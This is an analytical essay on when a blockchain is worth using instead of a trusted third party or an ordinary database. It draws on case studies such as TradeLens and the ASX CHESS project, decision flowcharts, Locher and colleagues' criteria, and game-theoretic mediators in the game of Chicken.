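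The sceptics are right that hashes and signatures are enough to expose tampering. Exposing tampering helps most when somebody can repair the damage, as Fina did by revoking the certificates. Hashes and signatures don't stop double spending, but a single operator can by checking the balance before each payment. Consensus is needed when payments are final and the participants won't let any one party do the checking.

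### Where the trust goes, and who puts things right

More broadly, Schneier argues that blockchains shift trust instead of removing it. Few people check Bitcoin's code or run a full copy of its ledger. Most choose a wallet and an exchange, largely by reputation, and then depend on both. When he wrote, miners depended on one company for most of their machines. When a ledger's users need to change its rules, as Ethereum's did after the theft from TheDAO, people have to decide outside the system.

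According to Schneier, morals, reputation, institutions and security technology keep people honest. A bank relies on all four. A blockchain relies heavily on security technology, and if that fails there is nobody to appeal to. A user who forgets a password or downloads the wrong file can lose everything. In *Schneier in Wired*, a 2019 reply on a cryptography mailing list, the computer scientist Peter Gutmann compared a blockchain to a car with no seatbelts or brakes. When a conventional payment goes wrong, he expects the bank, or in the end the courts, to sort it out.

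Stinchcombe (2017), in *Ten years in, nobody has come up with a use for blockchain*, makes the same point from the customer's side. He runs a financial service for vulnerable old people, who are more likely than most to read out a card number over the telephone. He says buyers want a payment system that gets their money back if the goods aren't as described. Moving money and recording the transfer are cheap and highly automated. The expensive part is deciding whether the customer is telling the truth, and that doesn't get any easier when many machines keep the records.

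He applies this to internet addresses. If a thief steals the key that controls a bank's web address, the bank needs a court that can order somebody to return the address. A ledger that nobody can override would make the theft permanent.

Some of the essay is out of date. Stinchcombe compared Visa's sixty thousand transactions a second with Bitcoin's seven and criticised Bitcoin's electricity use. Newer ledgers handle thousands of transactions a second, and Ethereum's change to proof of stake cut its electricity use by more than 99 per cent.

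The argument from recourse has held up better, but it depends on working courts and on banks that will accept the customer. Stinchcombe concedes that many people in Cuba or Venezuela prefer to deal in dollars, and that bitcoin could in theory serve them similarly. Even where recourse works, a buyer's right to reverse a payment is a risk for the seller, which was Nakamoto's complaint about banks.

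### What happened when rivals shared a ledger

If the sceptics are right, projects in which companies share a ledger should have struggled. Several did, for different reasons.

Maersk, the shipping company, and IBM announced TradeLens in 2018 to replace the paperwork that follows a container from port to port. By mid-2019, according to ABI Research's *IBM and Maersk's TradeLens Platform*, its users included five of the six largest ocean carriers, which together accounted for over half of the world's container volume. On 29 November 2022 the partners said they would take it offline by the end of March 2023. Maersk (2022) called the platform viable but said the industry had not fully collaborated, so the business could not support itself financially.

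This is the owner's account of its own failure, but ABI Research also describes the software as effective. Nobody seems to have complained that the ledger lost or altered records. In 2019, Schneier had already written that some companies didn't trust the system because it wasn't *their* blockchain. Maersk competed with the carriers whose data it wanted, and using a ledger didn't remove that conflict, since Maersk and IBM still owned the business. A plain database run by the same two companies would probably have met the same resistance and cost less to build.

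ASX, which runs Australia's main stock exchange, decided to replace CHESS, a system more than 25 years old that settles share trades and records share ownership. It began working with Digital Asset, a ledger software company, in 2017 and planned to switch over in April 2021, according to Finextra's *ASX takes A$250m hit after scrapping DLT-based Chess replacement project*. After several delays, ASX hired the consultancy Accenture to review the software. On 17 November 2022, ASX paused the project and wrote off between 245 and 255 million Australian dollars before tax (ASX, 2022).

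Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022) shows how the ledger caused trades to fail. Suppose five hundred trades all change the same broker's holding of the same share. The first to get through the ledger succeeds. Any others that started before it finished refer to an out-of-date record, so they fail and have to be retried. The longer each round trip to the ledger takes, the more of these collisions there are, and the step in which machines reach agreement made those trips longer.

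ASX's developers grouped trades into batches to get around this, but the batches ran into limits on message size. If only part of a batch went through, staff might have to repair the records by hand. Settlement runs of more than 100,000 transactions failed or ran out of time. Digital Asset had delivered 63 per cent of the planned scope for testing, and the proposed repairs would affect about 45 per cent of what it had delivered.

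Accenture's most damaging observation was that ASX was still "the central source of truth and final arbiter of outcomes", which removed many of the benefits of a distributed ledger. Brokers received a view of the records at a given moment, much as they would from any central system. The extra components kept open the possibility of giving brokers their own copies later.

The ledger was only part of the problem. Accenture rated the code as high quality, with about half as many lines as the old system for similar functions, but found that ASX and Digital Asset worked separately, reported progress differently and disagreed about requirements. In BNN Bloomberg's *Australian bourse pauses delayed blockchain project after review* (2022), David Ferrall, the head of another market infrastructure firm, said that ASX had made things harder by trying to reproduce its existing system on the new technology.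 The project did not depend on agreement among rivals, because ASX was a trusted operator adding a consensus protocol to a job it already did alone.

The aftermath illustrates the recourse that Stinchcombe and Schneier have in mind. In February 2022 ASX told the market that the project was "progressing well", although according to the regulator, ASIC, it was rated red internally. In 2026 the Federal Court fined ASX 20.5 million Australian dollars and ordered it to pay 3 million towards the regulator's costs, according to ASIC's *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct* (2026). ASX chose packaged software from Tata Consultancy Services for the new system, and the first part went live on 20 April 2026, according to Financial Standard's *ASX to pay $23m, admits misrepresentation over CHESS replacement*.

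**Trade finance and insurance.** Twelve European banks and IBM owned we.trade, which let small exporters get a bank's promise of payment that took effect once agreed conditions were met. It went into liquidation in mid-2022, when its shareholders wouldn't put in more money. B3i, which a group of large insurers and reinsurers started in 2016 to put reinsurance contracts on a shared ledger, filed for insolvency in July 2022 for the same reason. Both companies' owners were also their intended customers, so their refusal to keep paying is fairly strong evidence that the services weren't worth the price to them. It is much weaker evidence against the ledgers, because a shared database that saved its owners so little would have closed too.

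### Why rivals may still refuse a single operator

Defenders of joint ledgers answer that sceptics assume the operator will behave well. Suppose five banks connect their systems to one company's database. Once they have all paid to connect, the company can raise its fees. It also sees every bank's trades, and could sell that information or use it to compete with them. Dominic Williams, founder of the blockchain project Dfinity, commented under Narayanan's post that banks don't want a new gatekeeper.

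A jointly run ledger does limit what each of its writers can do. Like Bitcoin's miners, they can't spend other people's money or create assets. According to Greenspan, they can still abuse their position in two ways. If enough of them collude, they can keep a transaction out indefinitely, and whoever writes the next block can favour one of two conflicting transactions. The owner of a central database faces none of these limits.

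The answer works less well for prices and data. The banks still need someone to write and maintain the software, and that supplier can raise its prices too. Copying every record to every bank would show each bank its competitors' trades, so designers have to hide or filter the records, which makes the system more complicated.

Rivals can also own the operator together, as banks have done since 1973 with Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between them. If a cooperative overcharges its members, the profit belongs to them. A joint ledger is worth its extra cost to rivals who won't accept an outside company and can't agree on how to govern one of their own, but they must still agree on who runs the ledger's machines and who may change its rules. The experience of TradeLens, B3i and we.trade suggests that reaching this kind of agreement is harder than writing the software.

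### Bank ledgers and stablecoins

The closures don't settle the matter, because some private ledgers handle a lot of money. Broadridge, an American financial technology company, runs one for repos, short-term loans secured on government bonds. By late 2025 it handled more than 300 billion dollars a day. It was first built on Daml and VMware Blockchain, the same two components that ASX had used, so those components can work in a service built around them. The ledger records changes in who owns the bonds, which lets a bank borrow for a few hours without moving them between custodians. But Broadridge runs the platform, and it could record the same changes in a database.

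JPMorgan has moved deposits for corporate clients on a private ledger since 2020. By 2025 the ledger carried more than $2 billion a day, compared with roughly $10 trillion for the bank's entire payments business. Clients can pay at night and on weekends and can set conditions on a payment. They already trust JPMorgan with their deposits, so it is hard to see what the ledger gives them that they wouldn't get if the bank kept its ordinary systems open all night.

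In November 2025 JPMorgan also began offering institutional clients tokenised deposits (claims on the bank in the form of transferable tokens) on Base, a public network on which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase decides the order of transactions. The gain is easier to see here, because if the token and another asset are on the same network, one transaction can exchange them so that either both change hands or neither does. In September 2025 Swift said it would build a shared ledger with more than thirty banks for cross-border payments at any hour.

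A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed price, usually one dollar, out of a reserve of cash and short-term government debt. The total value of stablecoins in circulation passed 300 billion dollars in October 2025, and one company, Tether, had issued more than half. The tokens move on open ledgers, but their value depends entirely on a trusted party, the issuer.

Trust in stablecoin issuers has been tested. In March 2023 Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, disclosed that 3.3 billion dollars of its reserve, about 8 per cent, was in the failed Silicon Valley Bank. USDC fell below 90 cents and recovered after the American government guaranteed the bank's deposits. In October 2025 Paxos, which issues a stablecoin for PayPal, created 300 trillion dollars' worth of tokens by mistake and destroyed them about twenty minutes later, and Ethereum recorded both steps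 correctly. The GENIUS Act, an American law of July 2025 that takes effect by January 2027, requires issuers to hold a dollar of safe assets for every token and to be able to freeze tokens on a lawful order. It therefore supplies the kind of recourse that Stinchcombe found missing from Bitcoin.

If a stablecoin's issuer has to be trusted anyway, it could keep the list of holders in its own database, but it would then have to open an account for each of them. On an open ledger, anybody with a key can hold the token, including a shopkeeper in Argentina whom no American bank would accept as a customer. Some of this advantage exists because the rules are stricter for bank accounts than for tokens, and it might shrink if regulators closed the gap. One reader told Narayanan in 2015 that regulatory arbitrage was the only efficiency a blockchain offered. Most stablecoin traffic still comes from cryptocurrency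 trading and automated transfers, which fits Stinchcombe's view that speculation was the main use.

The rest of the advantage is that other people can build on the token without permission. Buterin (2015), in *Visions, Part 1*, conceded that a central server would be enough for almost any single application, and looked for the value of blockchains in a "long tail" of uses, each too small to justify setting up an institution. An exchange, a lending program or a payroll service can accept a dollar token on Ethereum without a contract with the issuer, and can combine it with other tokens in the same transaction. A company could in principle open its database to outsiders, but they would depend on the company to keep it open. No single company can shut outsiders out of Ethereum's ledger, although Tether or Circle can still freeze the tokens those outsiders hold.

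## Tests for deciding whether a ledger is warranted

Few people in this debate think a blockchain is always or never the right choice. Buterin conceded that a central server would do for almost any single application, and Greenspan sells private blockchains but turns most projects away. Many people have therefore tried to write tests that set out what the choice depends on. These tests ought to break a habit described by Yaga and colleagues, who write that most organisations start from "we want to use blockchain somewhere, where can we do that?"

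### Six questions

The best-known test is a flowchart of six questions in *Do you need a Blockchain?*, which Wüst and Gervais of ETH Zurich posted in 2017 and published in 2018. Only those who take part in consensus count as writers, and people who submit transactions, or read and check them, are readers.

| Question, in order | Answer that settles the matter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do you need to store state (data on how things stand)? | No | No database at all |
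| Are there several writers? | No | An ordinary database |
| Can you use a trusted third party that is always online? | Yes | A database run by that party |
| Are all writers known? | No | A permissionless blockchain |
| Are all writers trusted? | Yes | A database they all write to |
| Must the public be able to verify the records? | Yes | A permissioned blockchain that anyone can read |
| | No | A permissioned blockchain that only approved readers can see |

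A blockchain is a kind of database, so it is useful only when there is data to store. If there is only one writer, a blockchain adds no guarantee, because no other writer votes on changes to the records, and an ordinary database is faster.

Capocasale, Bruni and Perboli (2025), in *Technological insights on blockchain adoption*, reject the question about several writers. They conclude that the number of decision-makers matters, not the number of people who supply data. Suppose a chemical plant publishes readings of what it discharges into a river, and a regulator, a town council and a fishing club jointly keep the official record. Only the plant supplies data, but the three keepers can stop it from changing last year's figures. This view is closer to Wüst and Gervais's than it looks, because keepers who vote on which records stand are writers in their sense. The keepers may not need to vote,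 though. The plant can't spend a reading twice, so each keeper could hold a signed copy and compare it with the others, much as independent monitors do with certificate logs.

If a trusted third party is always online, the writers can send it every change to check. Wüst and Gervais say that a blockchain makes sense only for parties who mistrust one another and won't agree on such an intermediary. Five banks that could all use one company's computers but refuse to do so therefore answer "no" when asked whether they can use a trusted third party, and continue down the flowchart. The test doesn't examine whether their refusal is reasonable, which is the point on which sceptics and defenders of joint ledgers disagree.

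Wüst and Gervais suggest that a trusted party that is usually offline act as a certificate authority, which decides who the writers are and then leaves them to run the ledger. A central bank, for instance, might not want to check every payment between commercial banks, but it could license the banks that do. An offline party can also settle disputes. Wüst and Gervais expect that people can exchange digital goods without a trusted mediator, but that physical goods still need one when the parties disagree. Schwartzbach's arbiter fills this role, acting only when the buyer complains and never holding the money.

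Licensing still gives the central bank a lot of power. In the earlier example of four banks, of which one may lie, a central bank that licensed nine front companies would control the ledger as surely as a Sybil attacker would. Grüner, Mühle and Meinel (2018), in *On the Relevance of Blockchain in Identity Management*, therefore think that a system may not qualify for a blockchain if a trusted party grants the permissions. Wüst and Gervais would recommend a permissioned blockchain for the same system. The better advice depends on what the banks fear. A permissioned blockchain protects them from a licensing body that would hold up payments, provided that body stays offline, but it doesn't protect them from a rigged membership list.

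The next two questions are whether the writers are known and whether they trust each other. If the writers are strangers who can come and go, Wüst and Gervais recommend a permissionless blockchain. Their example is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), an investment fund or similar body whose rules are smart contracts and whose investors mostly don't know each other. A DAO should usually run on an existing blockchain such as Ethereum instead of starting its own. If the writers are known and all trust each other not to be malicious, a shared database is enough.

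The last question only determines which of two kinds of permissioned blockchain to use. Anyone who can read a ledger can check that each change followed the rules, whereas a central operator can show different people different records. Banks would rather keep their payments private, but the public might trust a payment system more if people could check the totals. Wüst and Gervais call the choice a matter of opinion. Cryptography can hide payment details while keeping the payments checkable, but it makes the system slower.

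### A supply chain on the flowchart

Companies that sell blockchains for supply chains promise a shared record of goods as they pass from farm or mine to shop. Several companies would write data to this record. Skuchain, which sells one of these systems, told Wüst and Gervais that a single source of truth would be enough for most supply-chain features. So an always-online trusted party could probably keep the record. If it couldn't, the writers would still be known, and the need for a blockchain would depend on whether they trust one another.

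Wüst and Gervais think a blockchain doesn't help companies track shipments, whether or not they trust each other's entries. Somebody has to record that a shipment reached the warehouse in good condition, and this person, or a machine under one company's control, can enter anything. If the other companies don't trust the entry, the ledger only preserves a doubtful statement. If they trust everyone's entries, an ordinary database with shared access is enough. Wüst and Gervais add that a secure technical link between physical goods and digital records might change their conclusion.

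This dilemma assumes that trust is all or nothing, which it seldom is. Suppose a fish importer records on Monday that a crate arrived at 9 degrees, which is too warm. On Friday some customers fall ill, and the importer wants to change the entry to 3 degrees. A record that nobody can secretly alter protects against this, though it can't stop the importer from entering a false temperature on Monday. Such a record therefore has some value even among companies that only partly trust each other. Opposed interests can also make entries more reliable. A farmer who delivers 90 crates may want to record 100, while the wholesaler who pays for them would prefer 80, so an entry signed by both is better evidence than either's word, unless they are colluding.

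But neither benefit needs a consensus protocol. Haber and Stornetta's time-stamps would catch the Friday lie, and a handover needs only two signatures. So Wüst and Gervais are too dismissive of shared records but probably right about blockchains, with one exception. If companies sell or borrow against goods in transit, one of them might pledge the same cargo to two banks, and preventing that requires either a single operator or consensus.

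More recent systems try to build a secure link between physical goods and the ledger. Eisa and Pardal (2026) describe AmBox, which connects temperature and humidity sensors directly to a blockchain to trace food. This removes the risk of a clerk entering a false figure, but somebody still has to install the sensor. If it is put in the wrong refrigerator, it will send genuine, signed readings that don't describe the food being traced.

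### Whether anyone needs a permissioned blockchain

David Gerard, who has written a sceptical book on blockchains, thinks Wüst and Gervais are still too generous. In a reply that borrows their title, *Do you need a Blockchain?*, he finds most of the flowchart plausible but says that people will "basically never need" the permissioned branch. Outside cryptocurrencies, he argues, there is nearly always already a trusted third party or central administrator that could run a database. His example is the United Nations' World Food Programme, which was the only user of its private copy of Ethereum. Even if other organisations had joined, he says, the agency would have kept ultimate control.

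Gerard also complains that Wüst and Gervais leave out append-only records that aren't blockchains. His example is Git, which Linus Torvalds released in 2005 to manage the source code of the Linux operating system. Git links each version of the code to earlier ones by hashes, and programmers routinely copy the whole history. Gerard quotes a Reddit user who ran Linux through the flowchart. The project stores state, anyone in the world can propose a change, programmers shouldn't need a constant connection to a central server, and nobody knows all the contributors. These answers lead to a permissionless blockchain, although Linux has done well without one.

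The Linux example fails on Wüst and Gervais's own definitions. The DSHR's Blog post *Do You Need A Blockchain?* (2018) quotes another Reddit user, who pointed out that people who propose changes to Linux are only readers. They edit private copies, and a small group of known maintainers decides what goes into the official version. If those maintainers are the writers, the flowchart no longer leads to a permissionless blockchain. Gerard had anticipated this answer, and replied that the definition of a writer isn't obvious and that confusion about it is one reason people see so many uses for blockchains.

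His main objection is harder to answer. Capocasale and colleagues give the best reply, which compares how many people a cheat would have to corrupt. A cheat can falsify a central database by colluding with its operator alone, but would have to collude with most of a shared ledger's keepers to falsify it.

Suppose seven firms could keep a record, and each has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. If one firm runs a database, the record has a 10% chance of being unsafe. If all seven keep a ledger that fails only when four or more collude, the chance is about 0.3%. A fault-tolerant protocol that needs more than two-thirds of the firms to be honest can fail when three or more are corrupt, which has about a 2.6% chance of happening.

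That is a real gain, but it depends on the firms being fairly honest. If each has a 40 per cent chance of being corrupt, then at least three of the seven are corrupt 58 per cent of the time, and the fault-tolerant ledger is worse than a single operator. The calculation also assumes that the firms fail independently. Seven banks that bought the same software from the same supplier share a point of failure, and if one bank controls the membership or the machines, Gerard is right and the other six add no protection.

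Members whose identities are known can also go to court. In a KPMG (2016) questionnaire, the supplier of one permissioned system gave legal contracts as its incentives and added, "If you're malicious, see you in court." Gerard could fairly say that the members therefore still have a trusted third party. But a court acts only after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't see every transaction or charge for each one. Firms might accept a court and still refuse to let a rival run the system day to day, so a permissioned ledger is sometimes warranted, though less often than its sellers think.

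### How far the tests agree

The United States Department of Homeland Security (DHS) drew up its own flowchart, which Yaga and colleagues reprinted and Vuorinen (2018) summarises in *NIST weighs in on the blockchain*. Under its six conditions, a blockchain may be useful if a group needs a shared, consistent store of data, more than one organisation contributes, nobody will ever change or delete an entry, none of the data is sensitive, the organisations disagree about who should control it, and they want a tamperproof log of everything written. Otherwise the advice is to use a database, or just email and spreadsheets.

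DHS asks about deletion and secrecy, which Wüst and Gervais leave out of their flowchart. Yaga and colleagues explain that a later entry can mark an earlier one as deleted, but the earlier one stays in the ledger, which may conflict with privacy law. However, DHS doesn't ask whether the writers are known, so readers can't use its flowchart to choose which kind of blockchain to use.

Koens and Poll (2018) reviewed thirty tests for deciding whether a blockchain is needed and found that some contradict one another. One treats complicated business rules as a reason to use a blockchain, while another treats simple rules as a reason. Two others give different results for the same answers because only one includes a question about whether the writers' interests are aligned. Koens and Poll also found that 25 of the tests include questions that don't help to choose between technologies. They thought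 many of the tests were biased, because every route led either to some kind of blockchain or to an unexplained "no".

Koens and Poll's scheme includes an alternative for each case where a blockchain isn't needed. If there is only one writer, they recommend a central database. If several writers accept one party's control, or agree to let a third party make the updates, they can use a shared central database. If the writers accept neither but their transactions don't depend on one another, they can use a distributed database, which spreads the data over many machines without having to order the transactions. If the transactions do depend on one another and the participants are known, Koens and Poll recommend a distributed ledger such as Corda, which many banks have used. They recommend a blockchain only if the participants are unknown. Even then, they recommend nothing for applications that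 must process more than about 2,000 transactions a second or store terabytes of data, because they knew of no suitable system in 2018. The speed limit is now out of date.

The tests give different answers for five rival banks that want to settle payments among themselves and won't accept an operator. Wüst and Gervais would recommend a permissioned blockchain. Koens and Poll would recommend a distributed ledger but say the banks don't need a blockchain. DHS would stop at the question about sensitive data and suggest an encrypted database. Part of the disagreement is only about terminology, because Wüst and Gervais count Corda as a permissioned blockchain, while Koens and Poll point out that it has no chain of blocks. The disagreement with DHS is substantive and depends on whether the banks can hide their payments from each other well enough. That is a question of engineering and cost, and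 it can't be settled with a yes-or-no chart.

The tests also differ on supply chains. Li, Sai and Urovi (2024), in *Do you need a blockchain in healthcare data sharing?*, built a flowchart from 27 reviews of the medical literature. In a table of case studies, they judge Drugledger, a system that traces medicines from maker to pharmacy, to be a good use for a public permissioned blockchain. They assume that its users care more about efficiency and long-term sustainability than about the initial cost. Wüst and Gervais would presumably have asked who checks that each package contains the medicine recorded on the ledger.

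Later reviews haven't found much more agreement. Preece and Easton (2024), in *To Blockchain or Not to Blockchain, These Are the Questions*, report that 77.5 per cent of published decision schemes are flowcharts. They treat each flowchart as a mathematical graph to compare their structures. According to the University of Birmingham's summary of the research, *Who needs blockchain?*, many schemes are near copies of each other, adapted slightly for particular needs, and their biases can lead people to choose a blockchain they don't need. Several flowcharts may therefore give the same answer because their designers borrowed from the same source.

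Capocasale and colleagues offer one of the newest schemes, with eleven questions drawn from the literature and checked with experts from a large European IT company. By their own comparison, no earlier flowchart includes more than five of these questions, and Wüst and Gervais's includes only one. They applied the scheme to the supply chain for a multinational's electric vehicles, then tested a ledger there with live production data. They concluded that a blockchain helps when governance is decentralised, but that industrial uses often need other technology alongside it. In February 2026, *Blockchain Technology for Public Services* still recommended that governments set up decision frameworks that begin with the problem and compare a blockchain with the alternatives.

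### Facts that a ledger can settle by itself

Most flowcharts start with the people involved and how far they trust one another. Locher and colleagues, of the engineering company ABB, start with the facts on which a deal depends. They asked when a ledger can completely replace a trusted third party, so that users don't have to rely on any particular person or company. If users still have to rely on one, that party could usually run something simpler than a ledger.

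Locher and colleagues' model consists of parties, the objects they deal in, and records. Each record has a position in the ledger, lists the parties and objects involved, and describes what happened. For example, record 4,012 might be "Anna sold plot 12 to Ben". A predicate is a statement about the records that is either true or false, such as "Anna owned plot 12 when she sold it". Validation, which they define more broadly than Mainelli and Smith do, then means determining whether the predicates that matter to a deal are true.

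A use meets the object creation criterion if every object either existed at the start or is created through the consensus protocol, under a rule the participants have agreed on. Bitcoin meets it because the protocol fixes how many new coins a miner may create.

Locher and colleagues explain what can go wrong when anybody can register an item on a ledger. If a watchmaker numbers its watches in order, a thief can register number 5,001 before the watchmaker has built it, and then claim to own it. Random serial numbers would stop outsiders from guessing, but an employee on the production line could still read the number and register the watch first under an invented name. Letting only the watchmaker register its watches would prevent this, but buyers would then have to trust it to register only real ones. If everyone trusts the watchmaker, it can keep the records in its own database and doesn't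 need a ledger.

A use meets the internal predicate criterion only if all of its predicates, the statements it relies on, are internal. A predicate is internal if the ledger's records are always enough to decide whether it is true, and external if they aren't. "Ben has received two coins" is internal in Bitcoin because the coins exist only as entries in the ledger, so recording the transfer is the same as making it. "The container reached Rotterdam" is external because the records alone can't show whether it arrived.

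Physical things can have internal predicates too. Locher and colleagues imagine a ledger that the whole world recognises as the binding authority on who owns land. If, by law, the owner of plot 12 is whoever the ledger names, then the entry that transfers the plot to Ben makes him the owner, and anyone can look up who owns it. Without such a law, the entry is only evidence, and a court or a registry might decide differently. The ledger can settle ownership because ownership depends on what people recognise, and they can agree to recognise the ledger.

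Something entirely digital can also be external to the ledger. If a smart contract sells a website's address, the payment happens on the ledger, but the buyer gets the address only when the registrar, the company that keeps the list of addresses, updates its own records. The registrar might delay, change its rules or go out of business. Locher and colleagues suggest that a ledger could replace registrars if everyone accepted it as the binding list.

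Legal recognition has limits, though. The state no longer has to be trusted to keep the land register, but Ben still relies on it to evict Anna if she won't leave. Stinchcombe's point about stolen web addresses also applies to land. If a court can take the plot back from a thief who used Ben's private key, the court has final authority, not the ledger. A law also can't make a physical fact internal. If a contract says that a courier's scan counts as delivery, the records are enough to decide whether delivery took place in the contract's sense, but the buyer may still have an empty box.

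### Seven uses

Locher and colleagues apply the two criteria to seven uses that companies had proposed or built. Only virtual currency passes both outright.

| Use | Object creation | Internal predicates | Who must still be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual currency | Met | Met | No particular party |
| Ownership of diamonds | Not met if customers can add stones | Not met | Insurers and mining companies |
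| Payments between banks | Not met | Met if the ledger is legally binding | Banks and governments |
| Insurance claims | Met for general contents cover, not for specific objects | Not met | Whoever inspects the goods |
| Local energy trading | Not met | Not met | Whoever inspects the meters and wiring |
| Supply chains | Depends on how members add goods | Not met | Whoever checks the goods |
| Container tracking | Depends on how members add containers | Not met | Whoever loads, opens and receives them |

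The diamond ledger identifies each stone by more than forty features. It is meant to help an insurer reclaim a stolen stone after paying the owner, and to make the stone hard to sell. Locher and colleagues argue that a thief could still profit by recutting the stone and registering it as new. The ledger's supporters had argued that thieves wouldn't do this because cutting destroys value, but Locher and colleagues reply that a stolen diamond nobody will buy is worth nothing. If an honest owner could sell a stone for 10,000 euros and a recut version would fetch 6,000, the thief gains 6,000 by recutting it. To prevent this, somebody has to certify where each new stone came from, so users have to trust the mining companies. The ledger also can't show whether a stone is lost or stolen. The paper concludes that the main companies could share an ordinary database with exactly the same functions.

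Payments between banks fail the object creation test because central and commercial banks create the money, not a consensus protocol. Locher and colleagues note that banks don't object to this, since it keeps them in business. Wüst and Gervais describe a design by Singapore's central bank in which banks deposit money with it and receive the same amount on a ledger, where they can pay each other immediately. On Ripple, a ledger for international payments, most dollars are promises from private companies called gateways, so users have to trust the gateways instead of the banks that used to pass payments along. Wüst and Gervais think that if central banks were the gateways, users would need to trust only the central banks, as anyone who uses a national currency already does.

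A ledger could show within seconds that a customer has already claimed for the same broken camera with another insurer, a check that could otherwise take weeks. But it can't show whether the camera is broken. Two customers could each submit photos of the same broken camera as evidence that their own was broken. The insurers in this example trust each other, so a shared database would find the duplicate claims just as well.

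In local energy trading, households with solar panels sell electricity to their neighbours, and smart contracts pay them according to their meters. A hacked meter can report too much electricity. Even with meters that haven't been hacked, if someone wires two one after the other, both count the same electricity and the household gets paid twice. The ledger wouldn't reveal this, so an inspector has to look at the wiring. Locher and colleagues expect sensors always to have this problem because they are physical objects.

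Another analysis reaches much the same verdict on supply chains as Wüst and Gervais, by a different route. Each supplier states certain properties of its goods, and somebody has to check each statement physically. When containers are tracked, officials may also open one on the way, and somebody then has to show that nothing has gone in or out. Satellite positions don't solve this, because people can forge the signals.

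### What the two theorems prove

Locher and colleagues state one theorem for the object creation criterion and one for the internal predicate criterion. Under these theorems, any use in which a ledger can replace a trusted third party meets both criteria.

They prove both by supposing that the criterion fails. If the participants neither fixed the objects at the start nor create them by consensus, some party can add an object without the others' agreement. No agreed rule confirms that the object is genuine, so some party or group must operate another mechanism that does, and anyone who relies on the object has to trust them. Similarly, if a predicate is external, the records don't always show whether it is true. Nobody can evaluate it then unless someone outside the ledger supplies the missing fact truthfully, which makes that person a trusted party.

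The two theorems show that a use that fails either criterion needs a trusted party, but not that a use that meets both should have a ledger. A family that gives its children points for washing up meets both criteria if the points exist only in the family's records, but a sheet of paper on the refrigerator is enough.

Locher and colleagues' proof about objects has a weak step. They say that letting one party add an object alone violates the agreement property of consensus, but that property, as they define it, requires only that honest machines hold the same records. All the machines can hold the same record that Bob registered diamond 17 on Tuesday, whether or not the diamond exists. The conclusion therefore depends on the other part of the proof, about who vouches for the object.

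The object creation criterion is also easier to meet than it looks. Anybody can put a program on Ethereum that issues a new token. Every machine runs the program and agrees on the result, so the token is created by consensus, which is all a purely digital token needs. If the token is supposed to represent a diamond, the machines' agreement can't confirm that the stone is real, because "this diamond exists" is an external predicate. So the internal predicate criterion decides most cases.

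Locher and colleagues reason that because somebody outside the ledger has to supply the fact, somebody has to be trusted. That step is open to challenge. Their proof about objects allows the trusted third party to consist of several entities. If any group counts, then ten thousand strangers voting on whether a ship has arrived are a trusted third party, but so are Bitcoin's miners, which would mean that no ledger has ever replaced one. If only a particular person or company counts, as in the question they start with, then the proof doesn't exclude a large group in which no single member matters. Grüner and colleagues propose a modest version of this for facts about people, such as their age or address, in which several independent issuers vouch for the same fact so that nobody depends on one of them.

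Locher and colleagues already accept such a group inside the ledger, where they assume that a majority of the machines follow the rules. They could answer that the two majorities differ, because every machine can check a signature for itself, while most of the ten thousand voters will never see the ship. The other machines can detect one that accepts a forged signature, but a voter who lies or guesses about the ship may leave no evidence.

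That is a good reason to doubt that a crowd will report honestly, but not a proof that it can't. Locher and colleagues say they don't consider whether incentives can lead the parties to act correctly. The theorem about predicates therefore doesn't rule out a scheme that pays strangers enough to find out and report the truth, without anyone having to trust any of them.

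## Whether the parties can do without both a third party and a ledger

People who won't rely on a third party don't always need a ledger, though most of the tests assume they do. Game theorists and cryptographers were working on alternatives long before Bitcoin. The parties can sometimes do the third party's job themselves by exchanging messages, or they may behave well because they expect to deal with each other again. Each of these alternatives works only for certain jobs.

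### Advice from a mediator

Game theorists model the trusted third party as a mediator, who collects private messages from the players and tells each one what to do. The mediator can't fine anyone or hold anyone's money, and the players are free to ignore the advice. The game of Chicken shows why a mediator can still be useful. Two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and each decides whether to dare or give way without seeing the other's choice. Each pair of payoffs lists the first driver's payoff first.

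| | Second driver gives way | Second driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| First driver gives way | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First driver dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

One driver daring while the other gives way is a Nash equilibrium, but two strangers cannot know who should do which. They can also choose at random. If the other driver gives way with probability *p*, the average payoff is 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) for giving way and 7*p* for daring. These are equal when *p* is 2/3, so if both drivers give way two times in three, neither can gain by changing. Each then has an average payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine.

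A mediator can improve on this by drawing one of three cards with equal chances: "both give way", "only the first dares" or "only the second dares". Each driver hears only their own instruction. A driver told to dare knows that the other will give way, so daring earns 7 and giving way 6. A driver told to give way knows only that the other is equally likely to dare or give way, so giving way earns 4 on average and daring 3.5. Both therefore obey, and each earns (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average. Robert Aumann described such arrangements in 1974 and called them correlated equilibria.

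The mediator has to keep the card secret from the drivers, because a driver who saw "both give way" would dare and collect 7. The drivers could instead toss a coin in public to decide who dares, but that yields only 4.5 each on average.

Advice can't make every deal work, though. In the camera sale, the buyer is better off not paying, no matter what the seller does, and a hint about the seller's move doesn't change that. A mediator that only gives advice can replace someone who coordinates people or keeps their secrets, but not an escrow agent who holds the money.

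### Doing the mediator's job by talking

Imre Bárány showed that two players with unlimited computing power can't replace the mediator just by talking. In Chicken, talk alone can't give both drivers an expected payoff above 14/3. In 2000, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin got around this limit in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* by assuming that neither player can break strong encryption.

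Suppose the drivers are Maria and Tom. Maria shuffles the three cards, encrypts her half and Tom's half of each one separately, and sends them all to him. Tom picks a card at random. He turns Maria's encrypted half into a fresh encryption of the same message, which he can do without reading it, and sends it back. Maria decrypts it and learns her move, but she can't tell which card it came from. She then reveals Tom's halves of all three cards, still in shuffled order, and Tom reads the one he picked. He already knew that one would be "dare" and two "give way", so he learns nothing more about Maria's instruction from seeing all three. Each also proves to the other that they followed the steps, without revealing the choices they made.

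If Maria catches Tom cheating, or he hangs up halfway, she plays the move that limits his payoff the most. In Chicken that move is daring, which leaves Tom with at most 2. Following the advice is worth at least 4 to him, so he does better by not cheating. Tom has reason to believe the threat because daring is Maria's best move if he gives way.

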